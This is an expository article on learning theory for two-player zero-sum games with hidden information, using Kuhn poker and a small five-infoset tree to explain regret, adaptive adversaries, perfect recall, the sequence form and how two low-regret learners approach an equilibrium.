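# Learning to play two-player zero-sum games with hidden information against adversarial opponents

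## The game, the learner and the adversary

In a two-player zero-sum game with hidden information, one player's gain is the other's loss, and neither player sees the whole situation. In poker, the standard example, each player knows their own cards and the bets so far, but not the other player's cards. Game theorists also call these imperfect-information games, or extensive-form games when they want to stress that the players move several times in sequence.

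A player who knows the complete rules, including the odds of every chance event, can work out a good strategy before playing. Learning theory studies a player who starts with little or no knowledge of the odds and payoffs, plays the same game repeatedly, and sees only its own observations and rewards. Its opponent may change strategy before every round, possibly just to hurt the learner. Even so, the learner can come close, on average, to the payoff of the best single strategy it could have picked with hindsight. When two such learners play each other, the averages of their strategies approach an equilibrium. How fast this happens depends mostly on the size of the game and on how the players explore it.

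### States, information sets and policies

The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov game. *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (Kozuno, Ménard and colleagues, 2021) states the version that several later papers build on. One play of the game is called an episode and lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the game is in a state $s_h$, which fully describes the situation, including any hidden cards. Chance draws the first state from a distribution $p_0$. At each step the learner picks one of $A$ actions, $a_h$, while the opponent picks one of $B$ actions, $b_h$. The learner receives a reward $r_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)$ between 0 and 1, the opponent receives $-r_h$, and chance draws the next state with probability $p_h(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h,b_h)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and actions. "Tabular" means that all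 the sets are finite and small enough for a table with one entry per situation that a player can face. The learner is called the max-player because it tries to maximize its total reward, and the opponent is called the min-player because it tries to minimize that reward.

Neither player sees the state $s_h$ at step $h$. The learner sees only an information set, or infoset, $x_h=x(s_h)$, which contains all the states it cannot distinguish from $s_h$. The opponent sees its own infoset $y_h=y(s_h)$, based on a different grouping of the states. The learner has $X$ infosets in total and the opponent has $Y$.

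Kuhn poker is an example, devised by the mathematician Harold Kuhn to be small enough to analyse completely. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of a Jack, a Queen and a King. The third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. If the first player bets, the second folds or calls. If the first player checks, the second can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet, and then the first must fold or call. The higher card wins a showdown.

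Suppose the learner moves first and holds the Queen. The opponent has either the Jack or the King, so there are two possible states, which together form one infoset. The learner checks and the opponent bets. The learner is now at a second infoset, "Queen, I checked, the opponent bet", which also contains two states. Calling wins two chips if the opponent is bluffing with the Jack and loses two if it has the King, while folding loses one in either case. The learner would like to call against the Jack and fold against the King, but it cannot tell the two states apart, so it must use the same probability of calling in both.

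An infoset-based policy is a complete set of such probabilities. The learner's policy $\mu$ gives a probability $\mu_h(a\mid x)$ for each action at each of its infosets, and the opponent's policy $\nu$ does the same at the opponent's infosets. Equilibrium play can require randomising. Kuhn poker, for example, has no equilibrium in which both players act deterministically, and in equilibrium the second player bluffs with the Jack a third of the time.

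The first player has three possible cards and may have to act in two situations (the opening move, and the reply to a bet after its own check). It therefore has six infosets with two actions each, or 12 actions in total. The second player also has 12, since it acts either after a check or after a bet. This total is usually written $A_{\mathcal X}$ for the learner and $B_{\mathcal Y}$ for the opponent. When every infoset offers the same number of actions, $A_{\mathcal X}$ is $X$ times $A$. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games*, use Kuhn poker as one of their test games, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A player can win or lose at most two chips in a hand, so adding two to the payoff and dividing by four puts it on this scale. A fold is then worth 1/4 and a winning call is worth 1.

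In Kuhn poker the players take turns, whereas in the formal model both act at every step. This difference is harmless because whatever the opponent does between two of the learner's decisions can count as part of the random transition from one to the next. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* that their algorithms only need each player's own decisions to fall into ordered steps. The model does require perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets its past observations or actions, so exactly one history of its own infosets and actions leads to each infoset.

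The model covers games of perfect information, in which every infoset contains a single state. The opponent can also represent several players. *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent* (2022) treats a game with several players as a two-player game by combining everyone except the learner into a single opponent.

### What the learner sees

Episode $t$ unfolds in this order:

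1. The learner settles on a policy $\mu^t$ and the opponent on a policy $\nu^t$. Neither changes it until the episode is over.
2. Chance draws the first state.
3. At each step the learner observes its infoset $x_h$ and draws an action from $\mu^t_h(\cdot\mid x_h)$. The opponent does the same with $y_h$ and $\nu^t$.
4. The learner receives its reward, and chance moves the game to the next state.
5. After step $H$ the learner revises its policy, using what it saw.

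The learner loses little by fixing its policy for a whole episode. With perfect recall, it never visits the same infoset twice in one episode, so it could not use what it learns there until the next episode anyway.

At the end the learner has only a record of its own path, $(x_1,a_1,r_1,\dots,x_H,a_H,r_H)$. This is trajectory feedback, which many papers call bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because the learner does not see the rewards its other actions would have earned. It also never sees the state or the opponent's infosets, actions or policy $\nu^t$. Kozuno and colleagues further assume that the learner does not know the transition probabilities, or even which states exist.

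Rewards sometimes reveal hidden information. If the learner calls with the Queen and wins two chips, it can infer that the opponent had the Jack. But calling with the King always wins two chips, so the learner cannot tell whether the opponent was bluffing with the Jack or betting with the Queen.

### The opponent

In Bai and colleagues' definition, the opponent may choose $\nu^t$ based on everything that happened in earlier episodes and on the learner's current policy $\mu^t$, but it must choose before episode $t$ starts. So the opponent may know that the learner calls with a Queen 40% of the time, but not whether it will call in this particular hand. Such an opponent is called an adversary, or an adaptive adversary where the distinction matters.

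Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*, describe the adversary slightly differently, as one that adapts to the past and to the learner's algorithm. This is effectively the same adversary, since anyone who has the algorithm and the full record of play can compute the learner's next policy. Some guarantees hold against an even stronger adversary. The regret bound of Kozuno and colleagues still holds if, in every episode, the adversary picks new chance probabilities and rewards as well as its policy, with the infosets and actions unchanged.

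An oblivious opponent is much weaker. It can choose any policies, however harmful to the learner, but it must choose the whole sequence before the first episode and cannot react to anything the learner does. Pasteris, Savani and Turocy (2026) assume an oblivious opponent in *Tracking the Best Strategy in an Extensive-Form Game*.

In self-play the opponent is a second learner, which runs its own algorithm on its own observations. It is not designed specifically to exploit the first learner, and it does not see $\mu^t$. *The Harder Path* (2026), which studies games where each player takes a single action, uses the term uncoupled learning when the two learners neither communicate nor observe each other's actions. An adaptive adversary could imitate an oblivious opponent or a second learner, so any guarantee against the adversary also holds against them.

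### Regret

Write $V^{\mu,\nu}$ for the learner's expected total reward in one episode when the players use $\mu$ and $\nu$. It lies between 0 and $H$. The learner's regret after $T$ episodes is

$$\mathfrak R^T=\left(\max_{\mu^\dagger}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\mu^\dagger,\nu^t}\right)-\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\mu^t,\nu^t},$$

where $\mu^\dagger$ ranges over all policies of the learner. It compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight, against the opponent policies that actually occurred. The aim is a regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so that the shortfall per episode tends to zero.

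Matching pennies shows why a learner has to randomise. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the learner gets 1 if the sides match and 0 if they differ. If the learner picks its side by a deterministic rule, an adversary that knows the rule can always show the other side, so the learner gets 0 in every episode. But over $T$ episodes the adversary must have shown one of the two sides at least $T/2$ times, and always playing that side would have earned at least $T/2$. Any deterministic rule therefore has regret of at least $T/2$ against this adversary.

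Against an adaptive adversary, it matters whether the maximum over fixed policies is taken before or after the expectation. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin in every episode, while the opponent tosses one in the first episode and from then on always shows the side on which the learner's first toss landed. The learner earns 1/2 per episode on average. In hindsight, one fixed side would have won every episode after the first, so the expected regret is $(T-1)/2$. But that side is unknown before play starts, and each fixed side has an expected total of $T/2$, the same as the learner's. Taking the expectation first and then the maximum therefore gives zero, a quantity called the pseudo-regret. Maiti and colleagues warn that the expected regret can far exceed the pseudo-regret when the adversary is adaptive, which is one reason why much of the work on these games aims for high-probability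 bounds on the regret itself. This gap does not arise against an oblivious opponent, because the best fixed policy does not depend on the learner's random choices.

A more basic objection to regret is that the formula holds $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^T$ fixed, although an adaptive opponent would have played differently against a different learner. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that the standard definition therefore loses much of its meaning. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner's payoff with what a fixed choice would have earned if it had been played from the start and the opponent had reacted to it.

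No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary. Arora and colleagues prove this with an example. Take some action that the learner plays first with probability $p>0$. If the learner opens with that action, the adversary assigns a loss of 1 to every action in every later round. Otherwise, every round has zero loss. The learner's expected loss is about $pT$, while playing any other action from the start would have given zero loss. Ordinary regret in this example is zero, since after the first move no action is better than any other.

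Positive results need an opponent with limited memory. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ when the opponent reacts only to the learner's last few policies and its reactions vary smoothly with them. The objection matters less to someone who wants to find an equilibrium, because low ordinary regret for both players is enough for that, and the argument uses only the policies they actually played.

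Letting the comparison policy change over time also makes the benchmark harder. Pasteris and colleagues compare the learner with sequences of $K$ stretches, each with its own fixed policy, so $K=1$ gives ordinary regret. With a parameter tuned to $K$, their bound against an oblivious opponent grows as $\sqrt{K H A_{\mathcal X} T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

### Equilibrium and sample complexity

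Regret concerns one player. The exploitability gap concerns a pair of policies:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\mu,\nu)=\max_{\mu^\dagger}V^{\mu^\dagger,\nu}-\min_{\nu^\dagger}V^{\mu,\nu^\dagger}.$$

Adding and subtracting $V^{\mu,\nu}$ splits the gap into the amount the learner could gain by switching to its best response against $\nu$ and the amount the opponent could gain by switching to its best response against $\mu$. Neither part can be negative, so the gap is zero exactly when neither player can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A pair with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

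If the learner in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time and the opponent does so 50% of the time, the value is 1/2. The learner cannot improve on this, but the opponent can lower it to 0.4 by always showing tails, so the gap is 0.1.

Sample complexity is the number of episodes that an algorithm needs before it can output an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium. Because the learner's data are random, the usual requirement is

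$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)\le\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\delta$$

for the output $(\hat\mu,\hat\nu)$, with a small failure probability $\delta$ that the user chooses. On the 0-to-1 scale for Kuhn poker, $\varepsilon=0.01$ means that the two players together could gain at most 0.04 chips per hand.

A regret of $O(\sqrt T)$ is at most some constant times $\sqrt T$ once $T$ is large, and a regret of $\Omega(\sqrt T)$ is at least some positive constant times $\sqrt T$. An upper bound describes what a particular algorithm achieves, and a lower bound applies to every algorithm on the hardest games of a given size. When regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt T$, running four times as many episodes halves the average regret per episode.

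Bai and colleagues, for instance, prove that one of their algorithms has regret $O(\sqrt{H^3XAT\,\iota})$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\iota=\log(3HXA/\delta)$, and that no algorithm can beat $\Omega(\sqrt{XAT})$ in general. Up to constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{H^3\iota}$. Logarithms grow so slowly that authors often drop them, writing $\widetilde O$ or "up to logarithmic factors". With $H=2$, $XA=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, $\iota$ is about 8.7, and raising $XA$ to a million only increases it to about 20. Fiegel and colleagues omit only logarithms when they write $\widetilde O$, while Kozuno and colleagues also omit powers of $H$, so bounds in this notation are not always directly comparable between papers.

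### A tree with five infosets

Kuhn poker is already a little large for calculations by hand. A smaller example has $H=2$ steps and, on the learner's side, five infosets:

| Infoset | How the learner gets there | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Start of every episode | L, R |
| $x_2$ | Always after L | a, b |
| $x_3$, $x_4$ or $x_5$ | After R; chance and the opponent determine which | a, b |

So $X=5$, $A=2$ and $A_{\mathcal X}=10$, and a policy consists of five probabilities. For convenience, we count losses instead of rewards, where the loss at a step is 1 minus the reward. The first-step loss is always 0, so only the second-step loss matters.

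Suppose a learner plays 100 episodes, choosing uniformly at random everywhere, and both actions at $x_2$ always give a loss of 1/2. If R always leads to $x_3$, where a gives a loss of 0 and b gives a loss of 1, the learner loses 1/2 per episode on average. The policy "R, then a" loses nothing, so the regret is 50.

Suppose the opponent now alternates. Odd episodes are as before, but in even episodes R leads to $x_4$, where a has loss 1 and b has loss 0. The regret is again 50, because a single fixed policy can play a at $x_3$ and b at $x_4$. If instead R always leads to $x_3$ and the better action there switches every episode, the regret is 0. A fixed policy can respond to what the learner observes but not to the episode number, so every fixed policy loses 50 in total, just like the learner.

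The learner has to learn all this from the two infosets it visits in each episode. After playing L, it gets no information about where R would have led. If R leads to $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ equally often, uniform play tries each action at $x_2$ in a quarter of episodes, but each action at $x_3$ in only a twelfth.

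## How perfect recall makes the learning problem linear

In the tree with five infosets, the learner's chance of reaching $x_3$ and playing a is the probability of R at $x_1$ times the probability of a once there. In a game with $H$ steps, such products have up to $H$ factors, so the expected reward is a complicated polynomial in the action probabilities. The best-understood methods for playing against an adversary assume that the learner's loss is a weighted sum of the numbers it chooses. Perfect recall allows a change of variables that puts the loss in this simpler form.

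### Perfect recall and the learner's tree

A player has perfect recall if, for each of its infosets $x_h$, exactly one sequence $(x_1,a_1,\dots,x_{h-1},a_{h-1})$ of its own earlier infosets and actions leads to $x_h$. Nebel and Mattmüller, in *Game Theory*, call this sequence the player's experience record. Two states with different records can therefore never share an infoset. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (Foo and Schipper, 2025) quotes Kuhn's 1953 description, in which the rules allow each player to "remember everything she knew at previous moves and all of her choices".

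The last pair in the record, $(x_{h-1},a_{h-1})$, is the parent of $x_h$. Every infoset after the first step has exactly one parent, and tracing the parents back always ends at the first step. The infosets therefore form a tree, or several trees if the learner can start at different infosets. In Kuhn poker, the first player has three trees, one for each card. Each tree contains the opening decision and the decision the player faces if they check and the opponent bets. The first player has no further decisions after an opening bet, so no infoset follows it.

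The learner decides which action to take at an infoset, and then chance and the opponent decide which infoset comes next.

### Kuhn's theorem

An infoset-based policy makes a fresh random choice at every infoset. A player could instead use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over complete plans that each fix an action at every infoset. The player draws one plan before the episode and follows it throughout. A mixed strategy looks more flexible because it can coordinate the choices at different infosets. The five-infoset tree has $2^5=32$ complete plans, so a mixed strategy has 31 free parameters, compared with five for an infoset-based policy.

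Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall gains nothing from the extra parameters. Every mixed strategy has an equivalent infoset-based policy, which reaches each point of the game with the same probability as the mixed strategy, whatever the opponent does. Foo and Schipper note that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out. If every mixed strategy has such an equivalent, the game must have perfect recall. A later section covers the problems that arise without perfect recall.

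The proof defines the policy's probability of action $a$ at infoset $x$ as a ratio. The numerator is the total probability of the plans that choose $a$ at $x$ and also choose every action on the path to $x$. The denominator is the total probability of the plans that choose every action on the path to $x$, whatever they do at $x$. Along any path, each denominator after the first cancels the numerator before it, so the product of the ratios equals the probability that the mixed strategy assigns to the whole path. If the denominator is zero, the player never reaches $x$ and can use any probabilities there.

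Suppose the learner tosses a coin to choose either "R, then a at $x_3$ and b at $x_4$" or "R, then b at $x_3$ and a at $x_4$", with both plans playing a at $x_2$ and $x_5$. The equivalent policy always plays R and chooses a with probability 1/2 at $x_3$ and, independently, at $x_4$. It drops the correlation between these two choices, which has no effect because no episode visits both $x_3$ and $x_4$. For the same reason, restricting the comparison in the regret formula to infoset-based policies does not weaken the benchmark.

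### Three products

The next step is to find the probability that the players reach a state $s$ at step $h$, where their infosets are $x$ and $y$, and then take the actions $a$ and $b$. Kozuno and colleagues and Bai and colleagues assume that exactly one history $(s_1,a_1,b_1,\dots,s_h)$ of states and actions ends in $s_h=s$. The probability is then a single long product, in which chance, the learner and the opponent take turns to contribute a factor. Collecting the factors by contributor gives

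$$\Pr(s,a,b)=\underbrace{p_{1:h}(s)}_{\text{chance}}\;\underbrace{\mu_{1:h}(x,a)}_{\text{learner}}\;\underbrace{\nu_{1:h}(y,b)}_{\text{opponent}},$$

where

$$p_{1:h}(s)=p_0(s_1)\prod_{k<h}p_k(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k,b_k),\qquad \mu_{1:h}(x,a)=\mu_h(a\mid x)\prod_{k<h}\mu_k(a_k\mid x_k),$$

and $\nu_{1:h}(y,b)$ is the corresponding product for the opponent. Perfect recall enters in the middle factor. All states in $x$ have the same record behind them, so the learner's product depends only on the infoset and the action.

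In Kuhn poker, suppose the learner checks the Queen with probability 0.9 and calls a later bet with probability 0.4, while the opponent bets the Jack a third of the time and always bets the King. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the learner calls against a Jack with probability $\frac16\times0.36\times\frac13=0.02$ and against a King with probability $\frac16\times0.36\times1=0.06$. The learner's factor of $0.9\times0.4=0.36$ is the same in both cases, so the odds at this infoset depend only on chance and the opponent, and the King is three times as likely as the Jack however the learner plays.

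### The sequence form

The numbers $\mu_{1:h}(x,a)$, one for each action at each infoset, make up the sequence form of the learner's policy. None of them is negative, and the numbers at each infoset add up to the number that belongs to its parent:

$$\sum_{a}\mu_{1:h}(x,a)=\mu_{1:h-1}(x',a'),$$

where $(x',a')$ is the parent of $x$, and the right-hand side is 1 if $x$ belongs to the first step. For the five-infoset tree, writing $\mu(x,a)$ for short, the equations are

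$$\begin{aligned}
\mu(x_1,\mathrm L)+\mu(x_1,\mathrm R)&=1,\\
\mu(x_2,\mathrm a)+\mu(x_2,\mathrm b)&=\mu(x_1,\mathrm L),\\
\mu(x_i,\mathrm a)+\mu(x_i,\mathrm b)&=\mu(x_1,\mathrm R)\quad\text{for } i=3,4,5.
\end{aligned}$$

The ten numbers satisfy five equations, which leaves five degrees of freedom, the same number as the policy has. Any ten non-negative numbers that satisfy the equations are the sequence form of some policy. Division recovers that policy's action probabilities. For example, the probability of action a at $x_3$ is $\mu(x_3,\mathrm a)/\mu(x_1,\mathrm R)$.

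The sequence form is not a probability distribution. The full weight of R passes to each of $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, because the learner does not control which comes next. For the uniform policy, each of the eight second-step entries is 0.25, so they add up to 2.

The linear equations and inequalities define a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or cube, usually in more dimensions. Each corner is a deterministic policy, and policies that differ only at infosets their own actions rule out share a corner. The sequence form stays small even when the number of plans grows very large. If R led to 30 infosets instead of three, the learner would have over a billion plans, even counting those that share a corner as one, but the sequence form would have 64 entries.

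Several researchers arrived at this idea independently. Romanovsky (1962) published it in a Soviet journal as *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, a three-page paper that English-speaking researchers overlooked for decades. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo used the same constraints for one of the two players in 1992. von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, used sequences for both players and named the sequence form.

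### The value and the linear program

To get the expected total reward, multiply each reward by the probability of the state and actions that produce it, and add everything up. Grouping the states by the learner's infoset gives

$$V^{\mu,\nu}=\sum_{x,a}\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\sum_{s\in x,\,b}p_{1:h}(s)\,\nu_{1:h}(y(s),b)\,r_h(s,a,b),$$

where $h$ is the step to which $x$ belongs.

Each term contains one entry of the learner's sequence form and one of the opponent's. The value is therefore bilinear, meaning it is linear in either sequence form when the other is fixed. In matrix notation it is $\mu^\top R\,\nu$, where $R$ combines the chance probabilities with the rewards.

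A player who knows $R$ does not need to learn at all, because the equilibrium is the solution of a linear program: maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. Write the two players' constraints as $E\mu=e$ and $F\nu=f$. For a fixed $\mu$, the opponent's best response minimizes $(R^\top\mu)^\top\nu$ over its own polytope. Linear programming duality turns this minimum into an equal maximum, that of $f^\top v$ subject to $F^\top v\le R^\top\mu$, where $v$ is a new vector with one entry per equation in $F\nu=f$. The learner can then choose $\mu$ and $v$ together:

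$$\max_{\mu,v}\; f^\top v\quad\text{subject to}\quad F^\top v\le R^\top\mu,\quad E\mu=e,\quad \mu\ge0.$$

The resulting $\mu$ guarantees the learner as much as any policy can against a best-responding opponent, and the same program with the players' roles swapped gives the opponent's equilibrium policy. von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, credits Romanovsky with the first proof of this result and notes that the size of the program is linear in the size of the game tree. In Kuhn poker, each player has six infosets and 64 complete plans, so a table of all pairs of plans has 4,096 entries. The program above has only 20 variables: 12 sequences and one constant for the learner, and seven entries of $v$.

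*Efficient Computation of Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games* (Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel, 1996) also uses the sequence form to find an equilibrium in games that are not zero-sum. The problem is then no longer a linear program, but it still has the same size as the game tree.

### Turning the opponent into a vector

A learner who does not know $R$ cannot write down this program. But once the opponent has settled on $\nu^t$ for episode $t$, everything in the value formula except the learner's own sequence form is a fixed number. Kozuno and colleagues and Bai and colleagues collect these numbers in a loss vector with one entry per action at each infoset:

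$$\ell^t(x,a)=\sum_{s\in x,\,b}p_{1:h}(s)\,\nu^t_{1:h}(y(s),b)\,\bigl(1-r_h(s,a,b)\bigr).$$

If the rewards are random, $r_h$ stands for their mean. Fiegel and colleagues write the same entry as a product of two factors:

$$\ell^t(x,a)=p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)\,\bigl(1-r_h^{\nu^t}(x,a)\bigr).$$

The factor $p^{\nu^t}_{1:h}(x)$ is the probability that chance and the opponent lead to $x$ if the learner plays every action on the way there. The other factor is the average loss from then playing $a$. An action with a very high average loss therefore still has a small entry if the opponent almost never lets the learner reach that infoset.

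In Kuhn poker, consider the infoset where the player holds the Queen, has checked, and faces a bet. Let $q$ be the probability that the opponent bets with the Jack, and suppose the opponent always bets with the King. On the 0-to-1 scale, a losing call has loss 1, a winning call has loss 0, and a fold has loss 3/4. The entry for calling is 1/6 for every $q$, since a call loses only against the King. The entry for folding is $\frac16(1+q)\times\frac34$, which rises from 1/8 when the opponent never bluffs to 1/4 when it always does. The two entries are equal at $q=1/3$, the equilibrium bluffing rate.

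Let $\langle\mu,\ell^t\rangle$ be the sum of $\mu_{1:h}(x,a)\,\ell^t(x,a)$ over all infosets and actions. The reach probabilities at each step add up to 1, so replacing every reward $r$ by $1-r$ turns the value into $H$ minus the value:

$$\langle\mu,\ell^t\rangle=H-V^{\mu,\nu^t}.$$

When the formula for regret subtracts one value from another, the two copies of $H$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathfrak R^T=\max_{\mu^\dagger}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\langle\mu^t-\mu^\dagger,\ell^t\rangle.$$

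This is the regret in online linear optimisation, a standard problem. In each round the learner picks a point $\mu^t$ in a fixed polytope, the environment picks a vector $\ell^t$, and the learner's loss is the inner product of the two. Because the total loss is linear in $\mu^\dagger$, some corner of the polytope minimises it, so at least one of the best fixed policies in hindsight is deterministic.

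The learner does not see $\ell^t$, only one path through the tree, and the section on mirror descent explains how it estimates the rest.

### Two episodes against a changing opponent

The five-infoset tree shows how the loss vector changes with the opponent. As before, the first step has no loss, and both actions at $x_2$ always have a loss of 1/2. In the first episode, the opponent plays so that R leads to $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $x_3$, the average loss is 0.8 for action a and 0.4 for b. The entry for a is therefore $\ell^1(x_3,\mathrm a)=0.5\times0.8=0.4$. A uniform learner gives this entry weight $0.5\times0.5=0.25$, so it contributes 0.1 to the learner's expected loss.

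The opponent switches policy before the second episode. Now R leads to the three infosets with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The new policy also makes different hidden states likely at $x_3$, so a now costs 0.1 there and b costs 0.9. The entry for a falls to $0.2\times0.1=0.02$, and its contribution falls to 0.005. At $x_4$, a costs 0 and b costs 1 in both episodes, while at $x_5$ both actions cost 1/2.

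| Infoset and action | Uniform learner's weight | $\ell^1$ | $\ell^2$ | $\ell^1+\ell^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$, a | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $x_2$, b | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| $x_3$, a | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| $x_3$, b | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| $x_4$, a | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| $x_4$, b | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $x_5$, a | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| $x_5$, b | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

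The uniform learner's expected loss is 0.525 in the first episode and 0.5 in the second, or 1.025 in total. We can find the best fixed policy by working backwards through the last column. The smallest losses at $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are 0.38, 0 and 0.40, so R has a total loss of 0.78, while L has a total loss of 1. The best fixed policy plays R, then b at $x_3$ and a at $x_4$, and the regret is $1.025-0.78=0.245$.

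Choosing b at $x_3$ is correct because the opponent's play led to $x_3$ much more often in the first episode, when b had a lower loss than a. The entries already include this weighting, so adding them up gives the right answer. An unweighted average of the losses over the two episodes would wrongly favor a, with 0.45 against 0.65 for b.

### Why the adversary can change almost anything

Regret depends on the opponent only through the vectors $\ell^1,\dots,\ell^T$. If an algorithm has low regret for every possible sequence of these vectors, it has low regret however the opponent chooses its policies, even if the opponent reacts to earlier episodes.

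The same argument applies when the game itself changes. In the example, a dealer could have produced the same $\ell^2$ by altering the odds after R and the payoffs at $x_3$, with the opponent's policy unchanged. The derivation still works if $p$ and $r$ also vary with $t$, so the regret bound of Kozuno and colleagues still holds. The learner's infosets, actions and parent relations must stay the same, because they define the polytope that contains both $\mu^t$ and $\mu^\dagger$.

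However, the adversary's probabilities for $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ after R must sum to 1, so it cannot choose just any vector with entries between 0 and 1. If it could set all the second-step entries to 1, the uniform learner would lose 2 in a step where the largest possible loss is 1.

### Hidden states and the order of moves

The derivation also assumed that only one history leads to each state. Perfect recall ensures that the learner's infosets form a tree, but the states of the game need not form one. For example, two different shuffles of a deck might lead to the same hidden state.

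This assumption mostly simplifies the notation. If both players have perfect recall, all histories that lead to $s$ contain the same actions of both players and differ only in the earlier states, so the three products remain valid if $p_{1:h}(s)$ is a sum over those histories. Fiegel and colleagues do not state the assumption. They use the probabilities of moving from one of the learner's infosets to the next under a fixed opponent policy, which are well defined as long as the learner has perfect recall.

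The formal model also places every state at a definite step $h$, which excludes some games. *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games* (Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer, 2015) describes a game in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player in turn guesses whether she was first, and earns 1 if she is right. Each player has a single infoset and decides only once, so perfect recall holds. But if the first player guesses at one o'clock and the second at two o'clock, a player who knows the time can tell whether she was first.

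A game is exactly timeable if we can give every state a time that is at least one unit later than that of the state before it, with all states in an infoset having the same time. To test for this, we can merge each infoset into a single point and keep the arrows between successive moves. Jakobsen and colleagues prove that the game is exactly timeable if and only if the resulting graph has no cycle. In the coin-toss game, the arrows run from player 1 to player 2 after heads and from player 2 to player 1 after tails. They form a cycle, so the game is not exactly timeable.

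Random delays can hide most of the information. If the first guess comes at a random time $i$ between 1 and $N-1$ and the second at $i+1$, a player learns whether she is first or second only when she guesses at time 1 or time $N$. With $N=101$, in 98% of plays neither player learns this. Every game has approximate timings of this kind, but for some games the length of play grows so fast with the required precision that nobody could ever use them.

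Bai and colleagues call timeability a mild condition that most real-world games satisfy, and their algorithms only need the steps to be ordered within each player's own tree. Perfect recall ensures this order, because every infoset has a fixed number of the player's own decisions before it. In the coin-toss game, each player's tree is a single infoset with two actions. The learner is right half the time whether it guesses "first" or "second", so both entries of its loss vector are 1/2.

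## What low regret guarantees

Regret compares the learner with a policy that could only have been picked in hindsight, but low regret also gives two guarantees that do not involve hindsight. A low-regret learner earns almost the value of the game against any opponent, and two such learners playing each other find an approximate equilibrium.

### A floor on the average payoff

The value of the game is

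$$v=\max_{\mu}\min_{\nu}V^{\mu,\nu},$$

the highest expected payoff per episode that the learner can secure against an opponent who knows its policy. An equilibrium policy $\mu^\star$ attains this maximum, so $V^{\mu^\star,\nu}\ge v$ for every $\nu$. Over $T$ episodes the best fixed policy in hindsight earns at least as much as $\mu^\star$, and therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\mu^t,\nu^t}=\max_{\mu^\dagger}\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\mu^\dagger,\nu^t}-\mathfrak R^T\;\ge\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}V^{\mu^\star,\nu^t}-\mathfrak R^T\;\ge\;Tv-\mathfrak R^T.$$

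Dividing by $T$ shows that the learner's average payoff is at least $v-\mathfrak R^T/T$. The learner needs to know neither $v$ nor $\mu^\star$.

The sums contain expected payoffs, but the learner's actual payoffs also depend on chance. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random terms, the actual total falls more than $H\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)/2}$ below the expected total with probability at most $\delta$. This margin is also of order $\sqrt T$, so its effect on the average payoff goes to zero as $T$ grows.

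In Kuhn poker, the value of the game to the first player is a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand. A low-regret learner in that seat loses no more than this in the long run, whatever the opponent does, and does better against a weak opponent. Suppose the second player follows its equilibrium policy, except that it always bets the Jack after a check instead of doing so a third of the time. Every equilibrium policy of the first player still loses exactly 1/18 of a chip per hand, because betting and checking the Jack are equally good replies to an equilibrium policy. The best reply to this opponent, which is to check every card and then call a bet with the Queen or the King, wins 1/6 of a chip per hand.

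The difference of 2/9 of a chip is 1/18 on the 0-to-1 scale. A learner whose regret is at most $\sqrt{CT}$ is therefore ahead of every equilibrium policy once $T/18$ exceeds $\sqrt{CT}$, which happens after $324\,C$ hands.

A low-regret learner's policy can still be exploitable. If the opponent in matching pennies always shows heads, the learner ends up showing heads almost every time, and a new opponent could beat that policy in almost every episode by showing tails. The floor on the learner's average payoff holds only because the learner keeps adjusting its policy.

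### Two learners find an equilibrium

When the opponent is also a low-regret learner, the averages of the two players' policies are safe. Let $\bar\mu$ be the policy whose sequence form is the average of the learner's $T$ sequence forms,

$$\bar\mu_{1:h}(x,a)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu^t_{1:h}(x,a),$$

and define $\bar\nu$ in the same way for the opponent. The constraints on a sequence form are linear, so the average satisfies them and is itself the sequence form of a policy. The value is linear in each player's sequence form, so playing any $\mu^\dagger$ against $\bar\nu$ earns exactly the average of what it would have earned against $\nu^1,\dots,\nu^T$.

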